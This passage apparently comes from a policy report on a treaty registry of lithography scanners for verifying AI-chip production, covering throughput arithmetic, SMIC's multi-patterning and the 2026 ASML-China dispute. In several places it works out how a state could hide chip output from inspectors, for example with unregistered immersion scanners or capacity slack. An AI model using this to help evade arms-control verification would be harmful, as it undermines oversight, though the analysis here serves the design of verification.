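W is the number of wafers a year, and E is the number of exposures each wafer needs on that class of tool. The rework rate, r, is the share of exposures the fab has to repeat, for example because a pattern landed out of place. T is the scanner's speed in wafers an hour, H is the number of working hours in a year, and U is utilisation, the share of those hours the scanner spends printing.

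A line that runs around the clock and processes 10,000 wafers a month, or 120,000 a year, needs 2.47 million EUV exposures a year at 20 exposures per wafer and a 3% rework rate. Patel estimates that an EUV scanner handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, which comes to 591,000 exposures a year. The line therefore needs 4.2 EUV scanners, or five in practice.

The speeds below for the DUV classes come from van den Brink's presentation, and the 70% utilisation figure is a rough average. Chen estimates that an immersion scanner processes 4,000 to 6,000 wafers a day, which is 56% to 85% of capacity for a machine rated at 295 an hour. Boom (2024), in a presentation on ASML's DUV business, reports that a KrF model rated at 330 wafers an hour sustains more than 5,200 a day, which is at least 66% of capacity.

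The last column of the table covers the memory for the same AI systems. Patel estimates that one gigawatt of data-centre capacity using Nvidia's new Rubin chips takes 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 DRAM wafers of all kinds. A line making 10,000 wafers a month could supply the 3 nm chips for 2.2 gigawatts a year, and those systems would need about 371,000 DRAM wafers.

| Tool class | Wafers an hour | Utilisation | Exposures per scanner per year | Scanners for the 3 nm line | Scanners for the matching DRAM |
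|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | 75 | 90% | 0.59 million | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Immersion ArF | 295 | 70% | 1.81 million | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| Dry ArF | 205 | 70% | 1.26 million | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| KrF | 260 | 70% | 1.59 million | 1.3 | 4.8 |
| i-line | 250 | 70% | 1.53 million | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The processor line has 11 machines, with each type rounded up to a whole number: five EUV scanners, two immersion, one dry ArF, two KrF and one i-line. At ASML's average 2025 selling prices, they would cost about €1.4 billion, about 85% of it for EUV. The DRAM needs 16 machines but fewer EUV scanners. A registry that concentrated on processor fabs would miss most of the DUV scanners that AI hardware depends on.

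The EUV speed is the weakest input. ASML rates the scanner it sells for 5 nm and 3 nm production at 160 wafers an hour, about twice Patel's figure, and its *Q3 2021 financial results* (2021) reports that customers have reached that rate. Much of the gap probably comes from the dose, the amount of light the resist receives. ASML told Semiconductor Engineering that an earlier model would slow from 170 wafers an hour to about 140 if the dose rose by half. The 160 rating assumes the higher dose, and a fab that needs an even higher one will process fewer wafers an hour.

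Patel's estimate is close to an ASML planning rule cited by Chen, under which one EUV scanner can print one layer on 45,000 wafers a month, or 540,000 exposures a year. Average output in 2021 was much lower. According to ASML, the cumulative number of wafers exposed with EUV rose from 26 million at the end of 2020 to 59 million a year later. With an average fleet of about 120 machines, that is 275,000 exposures per machine. At that rate, the line would need nine EUV scanners instead of five. But the 2021 fleet included early models, research machines and newly delivered scanners, so Patel's figure is the better guide to a production line today.

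Inspectors, however, would care more about the scanners' top speed than their typical one. If the five EUV scanners ran at 160 wafers an hour for 90% of the year, they could support about 25,500 wafers a month, two and a half times the declared output. Counting the immersion scanners as well lowers that limit, because two of them running 90% of the time could support only about 15,000. The fab could raise the limit to about 19,700 by printing some immersion layers on its spare EUV capacity. So even a complete count of both classes would leave room for nearly as many undeclared wafers as declared ones. To narrow that gap, inspectors would need to know how much each machine had been used, and the pulse counts ASML already collects could help show this.

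### Which classes can stand in for others

A finer scanner can print a coarser layer, but doing so is expensive. The table below gives each class's average price divided by the number of exposures one machine makes in ten years. It excludes the costs of masks, maintenance, resist and electricity.

| Tool class | Finest pitch in one exposure (nm) | Matched-machine overlay (nm) | Exposures for lines at 30 nm pitch | Machine cost per exposure |
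|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | 26 | 1.1 | 1 | €41 |
| Immersion ArF | 76 | 1.3 | 3 | €4.30 |
| Dry ArF | 114 | 4–5 | 4 | €2.10 |
| KrF | 160 | 5–7.5 | 6 | €0.80 |
| i-line | 440 | 20 | 15 | under €0.40 |

The machine time to print a KrF layer costs about five times as much on an immersion scanner as on a KrF scanner, and about 50 times as much on an EUV scanner. EUV masks are also more expensive, and Jones assumes that each costs six times as much as an immersion mask. A commercial fab has strong reason to avoid these costs. A government that wanted to make AI chips secretly might accept them, particularly if it could not obtain older machines without attracting attention.

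Physical limits also make substitution harder for some layers. EUV resist is too thin to stop implanted atoms, so the fab would first have to transfer the pattern into a thicker film. Immersion scanners have a shallow depth of focus too, but their operators can recover some of it by narrowing the lens aperture. Immersion is therefore a more practical substitute for the dry classes than EUV.

Resolution is the first obstacle to printing finer layers with less advanced tools. The fourth column of the table shows how many interleaved exposures each class would need for lines at a 30 nm pitch, as in the finest metal of TSMC's 5 nm process. Six KrF exposures could in principle fill in the pattern, but the scanner would print each line about 80 nm wide, and the fab would have to trim it to 15 nm.

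Overlay is the harder limit, because each exposure must land in the 15 nm gaps between the lines of the others. An immersion scanner's error of 1.3 nm uses up about a tenth of the gap, so fabs can replace EUV with immersion on some layers, and can make whole AI chips that way at a higher cost. A KrF scanner's error of 6 nm uses up 40% of the gap, and i-line scanners can't print these lines with any number of exposures.

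Coarser tools can sometimes replace finer ones. For a middle metal level with a pitch of 80 nm, two dry ArF exposures could replace one immersion exposure, and an overlay error of 4 nm would take up only a tenth of the 40 nm gap between lines. A fab short of immersion capacity could shift some of its work to dry ArF scanners, but it would still need immersion or EUV scanners for the finest layers.

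Overlay also matters between tool classes, because a via printed by an EUV scanner may have to land on a wire printed by an immersion scanner. Boom gives an error of 1.5 nm for matching ASML's newest immersion model to an EUV machine. A fab that mixed in old scanners for layers near the transistors would lose chips to misalignment even where the old scanners' resolution was good enough.

Dry machines would be convenient for a violator but not necessary. If all 25 dry exposures on a 3 nm wafer moved to immersion, the line of 10,000 wafers a month would need 1.7 more immersion scanners and could then run on five EUV scanners and four immersion scanners. On the same assumptions, one EUV scanner and one immersion scanner could print about 2,000 wafers a month, enough for the 3 nm chips in more than 400 megawatts of Rubin systems a year. That smaller line would stop whenever either machine broke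 down, and its owner would still need to get memory elsewhere.

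## EUV scanners: what listing the scarcest class achieves

A production line with a single EUV scanner can still make AI chips in quantity, so a registry of EUV scanners is not much use unless it lists all or very nearly all of them. EUV is the only tool class for which that looks realistic.

ASML already keeps a count of its EUV machines. According to The Economist's *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?*, the company told American officials in mid-2026 that it had built 340, including 26 since decommissioned, and knew exactly where each one was. That leaves 314 in operation. Outsiders can roughly check the total built, because ASML's published sales add up to about 341 machines through March 2026. But sales figures don't account for retirements, so an estimate based only on sales, such as 325 machines in use at the end of 2025, is probably about 25 too high.

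The machines are also unusually dependent on their maker. Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped* describes an internal ASML presentation, first reported by Bloomberg. According to the presentation, working scanners communicate continuously with the company, so it can notice an interruption or abnormal activity. Customers cannot take a scanner apart, move it and reinstall it without ASML's help. Retired machines are probably the weak point, since they presumably send no data, and 26 of them could supply many parts if nobody certified their destruction.

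EUV also does well on unrelated use. Its owners use it to make advanced processors and memory, some of which go into phones, PCs, game consoles and cars. But AI has been taking a growing share of these chips. Patel said in March 2026 that Nvidia had become the largest customer of both TSMC and the memory maker SK Hynix. EUV also meets the criterion of need, because today's leading AI chips take about 20 EUV exposures per wafer at 3 nm. It does worst on substitutes, because immersion scanners can do much of the same work.

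### How many wafers the world's EUV scanners can print

With a complete count, inspectors can calculate a ceiling on world output as they do for a single fab. The table does this for 314 machines, assuming 20 EUV exposures per 3 nm wafer and five per DRAM wafer. For whole AI systems, it uses Patel's estimate that one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips, with their memory, takes about 2 million EUV exposures.

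| Assumed speed | EUV exposures a year | If all went to 3 nm wafers | If all went to DRAM wafers | If all went to AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical: 75 wafers an hour, 90% of the time | 186 million | 9.3 million wafers | 37 million wafers | 93 gigawatts |
| Rated: 160 or 220 an hour, 90% of the time | 443 million | 22 million wafers | 89 million wafers | 222 gigawatts |
| Maximum: 220 an hour without a stop | 605 million | 30 million wafers | 121 million wafers | 303 gigawatts |

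The middle row assumes that about 100 of the machines are ASML's newest standard model, which it rates at 220 wafers an hour, and that the rest run at the previous model's 160. Nobody outside ASML knows the exact mix. Only the bottom row holds for any mix and however hard fabs run the machines, at least for scanners with today's rated speeds.

The ceiling is very loose for AI chips, because the rated figure is about 2.4 times the typical one and only some of the exposures go to AI. If AI takes two thirds of them, the rated ceiling is nearly four times the true output of AI chips, and if it takes one third, about seven times. These shares are illustrative, since no published figure separates AI from phones and PCs across the whole EUV fleet. A gap that large could let a state leave many of its AI chips unreported.

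Usage records for each scanner would close part of the gap. Inspectors would still need the fab's production records to tell an AI processor from a phone processor, because the scanner does the same work for both.

The calculation also assumes a fixed number of EUV exposures per wafer, but a fab can lower that number by moving layers to immersion scanners. A fab that cut its EUV exposures from 20 to 10 per wafer would get twice as many wafers from the same EUV scanners. Even an accurate count of EUV scanners therefore gives a firm ceiling only on EUV exposures, and the ceiling on AI chips also depends on the supply of immersion scanners.

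A complete count helps most when a single machine is missing. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs about $50 billion and needs three and a half EUV scanners, so each scanner supports about $14 billion of data centre a year. With only 314 machines in operation, inspectors could investigate every missing one.

The ceiling is also rising. ASML plans to expand its capacity for EUV and DUV machines by 30% in each of the next two years, according to Takshashila Institution's *ASML’s Blowout Quarter Is a Geopolitical Signal* (2026). From the 60 machines expected in 2026, output would rise to about 78 in 2027 and 101 in 2028. Before the announcement, Patel had expected ASML to reach 100 a year only by 2030. If the plan holds and few machines retire, about 540 will be in use at the end of 2028. New models will also be faster. Tom's Hardware lists one for 2027–2028 at 260 wafers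 an hour or more. Together these changes would roughly double the rated ceiling in two and a half years.

Production capacity can grow without new machines. ASML shipped its newest standard model at 195 wafers an hour and has since upgraded machines in customers' fabs to 220. The upgrade raises their output by 13% but doesn't change their serial numbers or addresses, so a registry has to record upgrades as well as moves.

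### What High-NA machines change

A High-NA scanner prints finer lines per exposure, so one exposure can replace two or three on a standard EUV machine. How much that adds to the ceiling depends on the chip. High-NA optics project a field half the usual size, so a fab printing a large processor has to join two fields, which is called stitching. Tom's Hardware reports that the current production model processes 175 wafers an hour without stitching and 135 with it.

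If each High-NA exposure replaces two standard ones, a High-NA scanner does the work of 1.6 standard machines on small chips and 1.2 on large ones. On layers that a standard machine can print in one pass, it does less work than a standard machine and costs much more. The six High-NA scanners ASML had booked as sales by the end of 2025 therefore add at most the equivalent of ten standard machines, or about 3% of the fleet. By then, customers had run just over 400,000 wafers on High-NA machines, about as many as the standard fleet processes in a day at typical speed.

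This will matter more later, since ASML said in early 2024 that it planned to deliver 20 High-NA machines a year by 2028, which could add up to 32 standard equivalents annually. But TSMC, which makes most AI processors, has ruled out High-NA for its next two generations, A16 and A14, and will use multi-patterning on standard EUV machines instead. Multi-patterning requires more exposures per wafer, so TSMC can print fewer wafers with each machine. So for some years High-NA is likely to raise the limit on output mainly for Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix. A registry can allow for this by recording each scanner's aperture and speed.

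### The dispute of June 2026

The dispute over whether an EUV machine had reached China became public on 19 June 2026, when Bloomberg reported that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had raised the concern with ASML's leaders in a series of meetings. ASML denied it the same day, telling Shah, Dey and Peverieri (*ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*) that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, nor any component, module or equipment "specially designed" for one. *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) reports that some industry observers ridiculed the idea that a machine had reached China, because the machines are so large and need so much help to install.

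The US government has not published any evidence. Officials told Bloomberg that they had information about exports of EUV-related equipment, including systems for transporting the machines, but would not disclose it because it was sensitive. People briefed on the claim described it to The Economist as "unverified" yet "not unfounded".

The Dutch government disclosed little more. In *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, trade minister Sjoerdsma (2026) told parliament on 10 July that the authorities had no current cause for enforcement action, and declined to say in public whether the Americans had shared any evidence. A week earlier, the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Vragen aan R over het bericht dat de Verenigde Staten ASML beschuldigen* (2026) had summarised the Bloomberg article as a report of rumours.

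With a registry, inspectors could have tested ASML's denial without entering China. They would have visited the 15 to 25 sites that hold EUV scanners, read the serial numbers of 314 machines and checked what became of the other 26. If they accounted for all 340 elsewhere, no ASML EUV scanner could be in China. The United States could also have requested the check without revealing its intelligence.

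SMIC, the Chinese chipmaker, bought an EUV scanner that never left the Netherlands. Registry entries need to record both owner and location, because a list organised only by location would not show that a Chinese company owns an EUV machine, and a list organised only by owner would not show that the machine is outside China.

A registry of complete machines would not have settled the claim about parts, because inspectors could account for every scanner without learning anything about separate parts such as a mirror or a transport frame. Some experts who doubt that a whole scanner reached China told The Economist that components might have, perhaps through ASML's suppliers or other third parties. ASML's statement does not rule this out, since it covers only what ASML itself shipped, and only equipment designed specially for EUV.

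Treaty drafters could narrow this gap by giving the main modules their own entries. Patel names four: the light source, the optics, and the two stages that move the mask and the wafer. For 340 machines, that makes 1,360 entries plus spares, and the modules come from a small number of factories in the United States and Europe. Tracking all of the roughly 100,000 parts in each machine would be infeasible.

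ASML's records also wouldn't help with a machine that China built itself. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team of former ASML engineers had completed a prototype EUV scanner in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen early that year. The prototype had not yet made working chips. The Chinese government wants it to do so by 2028, but most experts quoted by The Economist think a fully functional machine could take a decade. Patel acknowledges that China may have some EUV capacity by 2030.

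Other reports of Chinese progress deserve less weight. Tom's Hardware found no primary source for claims that Huawei would start trial production with EUV in 2025. It describes a rival design at Tsinghua University, which needs an accelerator ring 100 to 150 metres around, as an academic project. Still, a treaty meant to cover EUV should require parties to declare machines they build at home, including prototypes. Inspectors would have to find any undeclared machines through intelligence or satellite images, as they would a secret fab.

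### The case for listing EUV and nothing else

An EUV-only registry would be small and quick to set up. Five companies run nearly all the working machines, and one team visiting a site a week could see every one in the world within six months. A few days of inspection a year would cost little compared with a €240 million scanner. The registry would list every lithography machine that uses 13.5 nm light, so there would be no borderline cases.

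Governments already give EUV scanners special treatment. In *Moolenaar Urges US Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (Select Committee on China, 2026), committee chairman John Moolenaar calls the ban on EUV exports by far the most important chokepoint in US-China technology competition. But he wrote this in a letter asking for tighter controls on other advanced lithography machines that ASML still planned to ship to China, so he evidently does not think controlling EUV is enough.

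The main objection to an EUV-only registry is that fabs can make AI chips without EUV. SMIC and Huawei already make advanced processors on immersion scanners, and The Economist reports that some American experts expect the method to give China millions of advanced chips. The registry would not cover these scanners, so they would become more attractive to anyone who wanted to avoid inspection.

A registry that covered only EUV scanners would be lopsided. China is not known to have any in production, so its fabs would have nothing to declare. Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would open their most advanced factories to inspectors and learn nothing in return about the Chinese fabs that worry the US government. China might readily sign such a treaty, but the US Senate would have good reason to reject it.

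Besides immersion, another possible substitute is Canon's nanoimprint machine, which presses a pattern into the resist like a stamp and so has no exposure wavelength to list. According to Tom's Hardware, it prints lines as fine as 14 nm, close to standard EUV's 13 nm, and costs $15 million to $20 million. It is a minor threat for now because its overlay error of 2.4 to 3.2 nm is more than twice that of EUV, a single trapped particle can ruin a chip, and no major foundry has committed to using it for processors. Adding it to the list by name would take almost no effort while so few exist.

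The substitutes weaken the case for listing only EUV scanners, but not the case for including them. Whether an EUV-only list is enough depends on what the treaty limits. If the treaty restricts only the very largest AI systems, and immersion fabs cannot make enough good chips to build one, a list of 314 working scanners might be sufficient. It would not be sufficient if a few hundred thousand slower chips were enough to break the agreement.

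## Immersion ArF scanners: making AI chips without EUV

A country can already make a few hundred thousand slower AI chips a year without EUV. SMIC prints Huawei's processors on immersion and dry scanners, and needs surprisingly few immersion scanners to do it. The number it needs indicates how many a treaty registry could lose track of before the loss became dangerous.

### How double and quadruple patterning work

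A single immersion exposure can print lines that repeat every 76 nm at best. The finest wires in SMIC's newest process, N+3, repeat every 32.5 nm. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) measured this in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* by slicing through a Huawei phone processor and examining it under an electron microscope. Fabs have two ways to print patterns this much finer than the single-exposure limit.

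One method is to interleave several exposures. The fab etches each set of lines into the same hard film on top of the wafer before it prints the next set in the gaps. A final etch carries the combined pattern into the material underneath. Three or four rounds make the pattern finer still. A lithographer using the pen name Lithos Graphien writes in *Litho World & Commerce* (2023) that the 7 nm node needed three to four passes for a handful of critical layers.

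The other way, self-aligned double patterning, gets all the lines from one exposure:

1. The fab prints lines at twice the final pitch and etches them into a sacrificial film.
2. It coats the wafer evenly with a second material, which also covers the sides of the lines.
3. It etches straight down until the coating remains only on the sides.
4. It dissolves the sacrificial lines, which leaves two thin walls for each one.
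5. It etches the layer below, using the walls as a mask.

The walls are evenly spaced only when w = P/2 − t, where w is the width of the printed lines, P is their pitch and t is the coating thickness. At that width, the gap left by each dissolved line, w, equals the gap between one line's walls and the next line's, P − w − 2t. For example, 20 nm lines printed every 80 nm, with a 20 nm coating, give walls that repeat every 40 nm.

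In quadruple patterning, the fab treats these walls as new sacrificial lines and repeats steps 2 to 4, so each printed line becomes four. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC makes its transistor fins this way, starting from lines 128 nm apart and ending with fins 32 nm apart. The wires 32.5 nm apart also fit quadruple patterning. The next two metal levels, at 38 and 40 nm, fit double patterning. At half of 76 nm, 38 nm is about the limit of that method.

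Sidewall films produce long unbroken lines, so the fab needs more exposures to cut them into separate wires. When wires are spaced 32.5 nm apart, side-by-side cuts on neighbouring wires are too close for one immersion exposure. Cuts two wires apart (65 nm) are also too close, but cuts three wires apart (97.5 nm) are not. A fab that wanted to cut any wire anywhere would therefore need three cut exposures in addition to the first exposure, which makes the lines. EUV can print the same layer in a single exposure. Chip designers can reduce the number of cut exposures by avoiding awkward layouts.

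### The cost in overlay and yield

When a fab interleaves several exposures, their overlay errors accumulate. If the second exposure is 2.5 nm off from the first, and the third is independently 2.5 nm off from the second, the typical error between the first and third is √(2.5² + 2.5²), or about 3.5 nm. Lithos Graphien suggests that a matched-machine overlay of about 2.5 nm was already too poor for multi-patterning at 7 nm.

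Self-aligned patterning avoids this problem for the lines, because the coating sets their positions. It is instead sensitive to the width of the sacrificial lines. If those in the 80 nm example are 2 nm too wide, the gaps alternate between 22 and 18 nm. Ahmad and Wagner found that the widths of SMIC's finest wires vary in this way, from 21.5 to 24 nm. The cuts still depend on overlay, because each has to sever one wire and miss its neighbours.

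A fab can improve overlay by using more scanner time. It can send each wafer back to the same scanner for every exposure of a layer, which nearly halves the error, according to Lithos Graphien. It can also run the scanner more slowly and measure more alignment marks, or strip the resist and print again with corrections. A fab that reprints 30% of its exposures needs 30% more scanners.

Most fabs avoid tying wafers to one scanner because a breakdown would delay every wafer assigned to it. That risk is modest, since immersion scanners are available more than 97% of the time. It would also matter less to a secret fab, which might have only two or three scanners and could easily schedule its work around them.

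Making 7 nm chips without EUV can take 25 more patterning steps than making them with it, and each extra step can ruin chips. If each extra step spoiled 1% of the chips, the fab would lose 22% of its output, and at 3% it would lose more than half. These rates are only illustrative.

Defects ruin a larger share of large chips than of small ones. A wafer is cut into individual pieces of silicon called dies. If defects land at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, the share of good dies is e^(−A × D), where A is the area of a die in square centimetres. Epoch AI, a research group, thinks this is why Huawei switched to smaller dies. Its main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two dies of about 665 mm² each, while the Ascend 950 of 2026 has two of about 400 mm².

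### What SMIC and Huawei have made

SMIC shipped its first 7 nm chips in 2022, and Huawei used the second generation of the process in a phone in late 2023. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the third generation, N+3, in Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor. Ahmad and Wagner measured 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre for N+3, slightly more than the 107.7 million for TSMC's N6, a mature process that uses some EUV.

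The chips are much less efficient than the best foreign ones. Apple's low-power core is 20% faster than the Kirin's main core and draws 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for the Kirin core. Ahmad and Wagner attribute the gap to both Huawei's designs and SMIC's process, which is several generations behind the leading edge.

SMIC could next match the density of TSMC's 5 nm process, probably by using quadruple patterning on more metal levels. Each such change raises costs and leaves less room for error. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than 5 nm-class density before the end of the decade. So unless China's own EUV project succeeds early, China will still rely on immersion scanners to make AI chips during the first years of any treaty signed soon.

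Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips will have as much total computing power as 880,000 of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips. That is less than 4% of the computing power Nvidia will produce in 2026. About 430,000 of Huawei's chips will be 910Cs, which may use dies made by TSMC instead of SMIC. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. The other 1.07 million chips will be Ascend 950s, which need about 2.1 million dies from SMIC.

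Patel and colleagues conservatively forecast that SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Demand is strong. SMIC as a whole used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to Luke James's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (2026). TMTPost's *华为43%，寒武11%* reports that Huawei has taken 43% of SMIC's advanced capacity for the year and Cambricon, another Chinese AI chip designer, has taken 11%.

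Scanner supply probably doesn't limit production. Epoch AI and Patel and colleagues both point to a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call SMIC's limited 7 nm capacity a more immediate constraint than chip design. But something other than scanners could be limiting that capacity, such as low yields or a shortage of etching machines.

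The available yield figures are estimates, and the most specific are for 5 nm, not 7 nm. Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres cite yields as low as 20% for SMIC's 5 nm process, and costs 40–50% above TSMC's, in the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole*. A press report reposted in SemiWiki's *China's largest foundry SMIC to start full-scale 5nm operation next year* forecasts a yield of about 30%. For the 7 nm processes that SMIC uses for Ascend dies, Patel and colleagues say only that yields are poor.

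A registry that listed only SMIC's scanners would soon be too narrow, because SMIC may not remain the only producer. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* covers a report that SMIC's rival Hua Hong has begun making 7 nm chips, perhaps on older ASML machines. Ahmad and Wagner say that SMIC is licensing its two latest processes to Hua Hong at the government's direction.

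### Checking the estimate of several million wafers

Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that the immersion scanners Chinese firms bought in 2024 alone could support several million 7 nm-class wafers. They do not say over what period, but their calculation is for one year.

The estimate of about 90 scanners assumes that 70% of the 129 immersion scanners ASML sold in 2024 went to China. This is reasonable, because China accounted for about 66% of ASML's non-EUV sales by value that year, which would give 85.

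Next they estimate that each scanner can make at most 2.4 million exposures a year, based on 275 wafers an hour for all 8,760 hours. That speed is the low end of their range of 275 to 330, but the calculation assumes that the scanner never stops. At 70% utilisation, the average used earlier for DUV scanners, the figure falls to 1.69 million.

Converting exposures into wafers requires knowing how many immersion exposures each wafer needs. Fedasiuk and Torres cite more than 80 lithography steps for a 7 nm chip and add that a fab without EUV must double or quadruple about a dozen layers. This probably counts some exposures twice, because TSMC's first 7 nm process also had no EUV, and a figure of about 87 masks for TSMC's 7 nm chips presumably already includes the extra masks for multi-patterning. If dry scanners handle 25 to 35 of those 87 exposures, immersion scanners handle the other 52 to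 62.

The calculations below assume 50, which slightly favours the producer. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* reconstructs N+3's complete mask set, so treaty drafters could replace this assumption with a real count.

| Assumption, each added to the ones above | Immersion exposures a year | 7 nm-class wafers a year |
|---|---|---|
| 90 scanners at 275 wafers an hour without a stop | 217 million | 4.3 million |
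| Scanners run 70% of the time | 152 million | 3.0 million |
| Scanners run at half speed for better alignment | 76 million | 1.5 million |
| One scanner in five makes advanced logic | 15 million | 0.3 million |

"Several million" is therefore correct as a theoretical maximum, but a realistic figure is about one-fourteenth of that. The assumption of half speed is deliberately cautious, since only the critical layers need such careful alignment.

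The last correction makes the biggest difference and is the hardest to estimate. SMIC's forecast capacity of 60,000 advanced wafers a month is 720,000 a year, which requires 36 million immersion exposures. Running at half speed, 43 scanners could do this, about one in eight of the roughly 350 in China. A share of one in five leaves some room for Hua Hong and for the fabs Huawei is building itself.

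Memory makers need at least as many. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, to process 257,000 wafers a month in 2026. At 20 to 30 immersion exposures a wafer, that takes 37 to 55 scanners running at normal speed. The upper figure includes the extra exposures CXMT needs because it has no EUV. The remaining scanners are in flash memory fabs, mature logic fabs, research lines and possibly storage.

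These corrections don't undermine Fedasiuk and Torres' main conclusion that China has enough immersion scanners to make far more AI chips than it does. At 20 good dies a wafer, 300,000 wafers would yield 6 million Ascend dies, nearly four times the 1.6 million they give as Huawei's target for 2026. This counts only one year's purchases.

### How few scanners would be enough

For a registry, it is more useful to calculate how many scanners Huawei would need to print the 1.6 million dies. A 300 mm wafer holds about 80 dies of the 910C's size. If one in four works, each wafer yields about 20 good dies, and Huawei needs about 80,000 wafers. At 50 immersion exposures a wafer, that is 4 million exposures. Two scanners running at full speed could make that many in less than a year.

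| Assumption, each added to the ones above | Exposures needed | Exposures per scanner per year | Scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 275 wafers an hour without a stop | 4.0 million | 2.41 million | 1.7 |
| 70% utilisation | 4.0 million | 1.69 million | 2.4 |
| Half speed for better alignment | 4.0 million | 0.84 million | 4.7 |
| 30% of exposures repeated | 5.2 million | 0.84 million | 6.2 |
| 10 good dies and 60 exposures a wafer | 12.5 million | 0.84 million | 14.8 |

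Seven scanners is a sensible planning figure, and even the most pessimistic row gives only 15. Fewer than seven could be enough, because smaller dies waste less of the wafer. A yield of one good die in four at 665 mm² implies about 0.21 defects per square centimetre. At that defect rate, a wafer of 400 mm² dies like those in the Ascend 950 would yield about 62 good ones. Two scanners could then print 1.6 million good dies a year, even at half speed with 30% of exposures repeated. But the Ascend 950 uses the harder N+3 process, so its defect rate may be higher.

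Each chip uses two dies, so 1.6 million dies make 800,000 chips before packaging losses. Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* cites industry sources who said that about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging. That would leave 600,000 chips. If each has half the computing power of an H100, as Epoch AI rates the Ascend 950, together they equal about 300,000 H100s. Each of the seven scanners then supports about 43,000 H100-equivalents a year, and a registry that missed two scanners could miss the capacity to make about 86,000 a year.

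Seven scanners are 2% of China's immersion fleet and at most half a percent of the world's 1,400 to 2,000. A registry that was 99% complete would be missing 14 to 20 machines worldwide, at least twice the seven a violator needs. The registry therefore has to be more than 99.5% complete, and inspectors have to follow up nearly every gap, because they could not assume that a missing scanner had an innocent explanation, though some would.

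Besides scanners, a violator would need etching and deposition machines, skilled engineers and memory, whose supply already limits Huawei's production. These requirements make a secret fab less likely, but they do not make the registry more accurate, and they matter less for hidden production inside a declared fab that already has the equipment.

Fedasiuk and Torres report that immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often carries out on site. This helps inspectors somewhat, because a hidden scanner would have to do without ASML's service. But according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, Chinese fabs already repair older ASML machines with third-party engineers and grey-market parts, in preparation for a ban on servicing.

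ASML's records also exclude machines built in China. The state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna reportedly plans to build about five immersion scanners in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The first will go to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT for testing. Nobody has published their speed or overlay, and Tom's Hardware notes that many critical components still come from Japan. @lithos_graphein dismisses forecasts that China will be able to match the restricted ASML models by 2030.

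Even so, 20 machines would be nearly three times the planning figure of seven. Even if they were slower than ASML's, they would matter if they printed well enough for a government willing to accept low yields. As with EUV, parties would have to declare the machines they build at home and give inspectors access to the factories that build them.

### The ordinary work of the same machines

Most immersion scanners are not used to make AI processors. They print the finest layers of 28 nm logic chips, which are used in products such as cars, televisions and network equipment, and they are used heavily in making DRAM and flash memory. Flash makers add capacity by stacking more layers of memory cells instead of shrinking the cells, so Lithos Graphien predicts that they will never need EUV and can use any immersion scanner, however old.

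Zhang (2026), in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, reports that CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion), about seven times its revenue a year earlier. The company has three fabs and is selling DRAM during a worldwide shortage. Some of this memory goes into AI servers, but much of it goes into phones and PCs.

If seven scanners can print all of Huawei's dies for a year, the other 343 of China's 350 immersion scanners would be used for something else. The share used for AI chips would be higher outside China, because fabs that make AI chips with EUV also print many of the layers on immersion scanners. Still, adding immersion scanners to the registry would mean inspecting 60 to 200 sites instead of 15 to 25, and many of the added sites would belong to companies that have never made an AI processor.

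Those companies would have reason to object. Usage records are more sensitive than a list of serial numbers, which reveals little. A competitor who knew how many exposures a memory fab made and how many wafers it shipped could work out how many exposures each wafer takes, and perhaps how often the fab has to repeat them. That would reveal a good deal about the fab's process and costs.

China would also have political objections. It would have to disclose where about 350 machines are and who owns them. While the US Congress considers the MATCH Act, Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that Washington would use that list to enforce its export controls.

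A treaty meant to prevent secret production on the scale Huawei has already reached has to list every immersion scanner, including those in memory and mature logic fabs. Even a scanner that has only ever made memory can print the critical layers of an AI chip once its owner moves it to a suitable fab and changes the masks. If the treaty exempted these scanners, a violator would acquire the seven it needs from among them, because nobody would be counting them.

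## Dry ArF, KrF and i-line tools: whether the older thousands matter

Seven immersion scanners could print the critical layers of Huawei's AI chips for a year, but a chip also needs all its other layers to work. Of the roughly 87 exposures on a 7 nm wafer, about 37 would normally be done on dry ArF, KrF and i-line machines. This does not necessarily mean that a registry has to count all of these machines.

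AI chips need layers that the older machines normally print, but that doesn't mean the number of older machines limits how many AI chips anyone can make. These machines are plentiful, their owners resell them, and finer scanners can do nearly all of their work.

### Why older machines do not limit output

Suppose the scanners of class i can make Cᵢ exposures a year, and each wafer needs Eᵢ exposures on that class. The fab's output is then

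Output = min (Cᵢ / Eᵢ)

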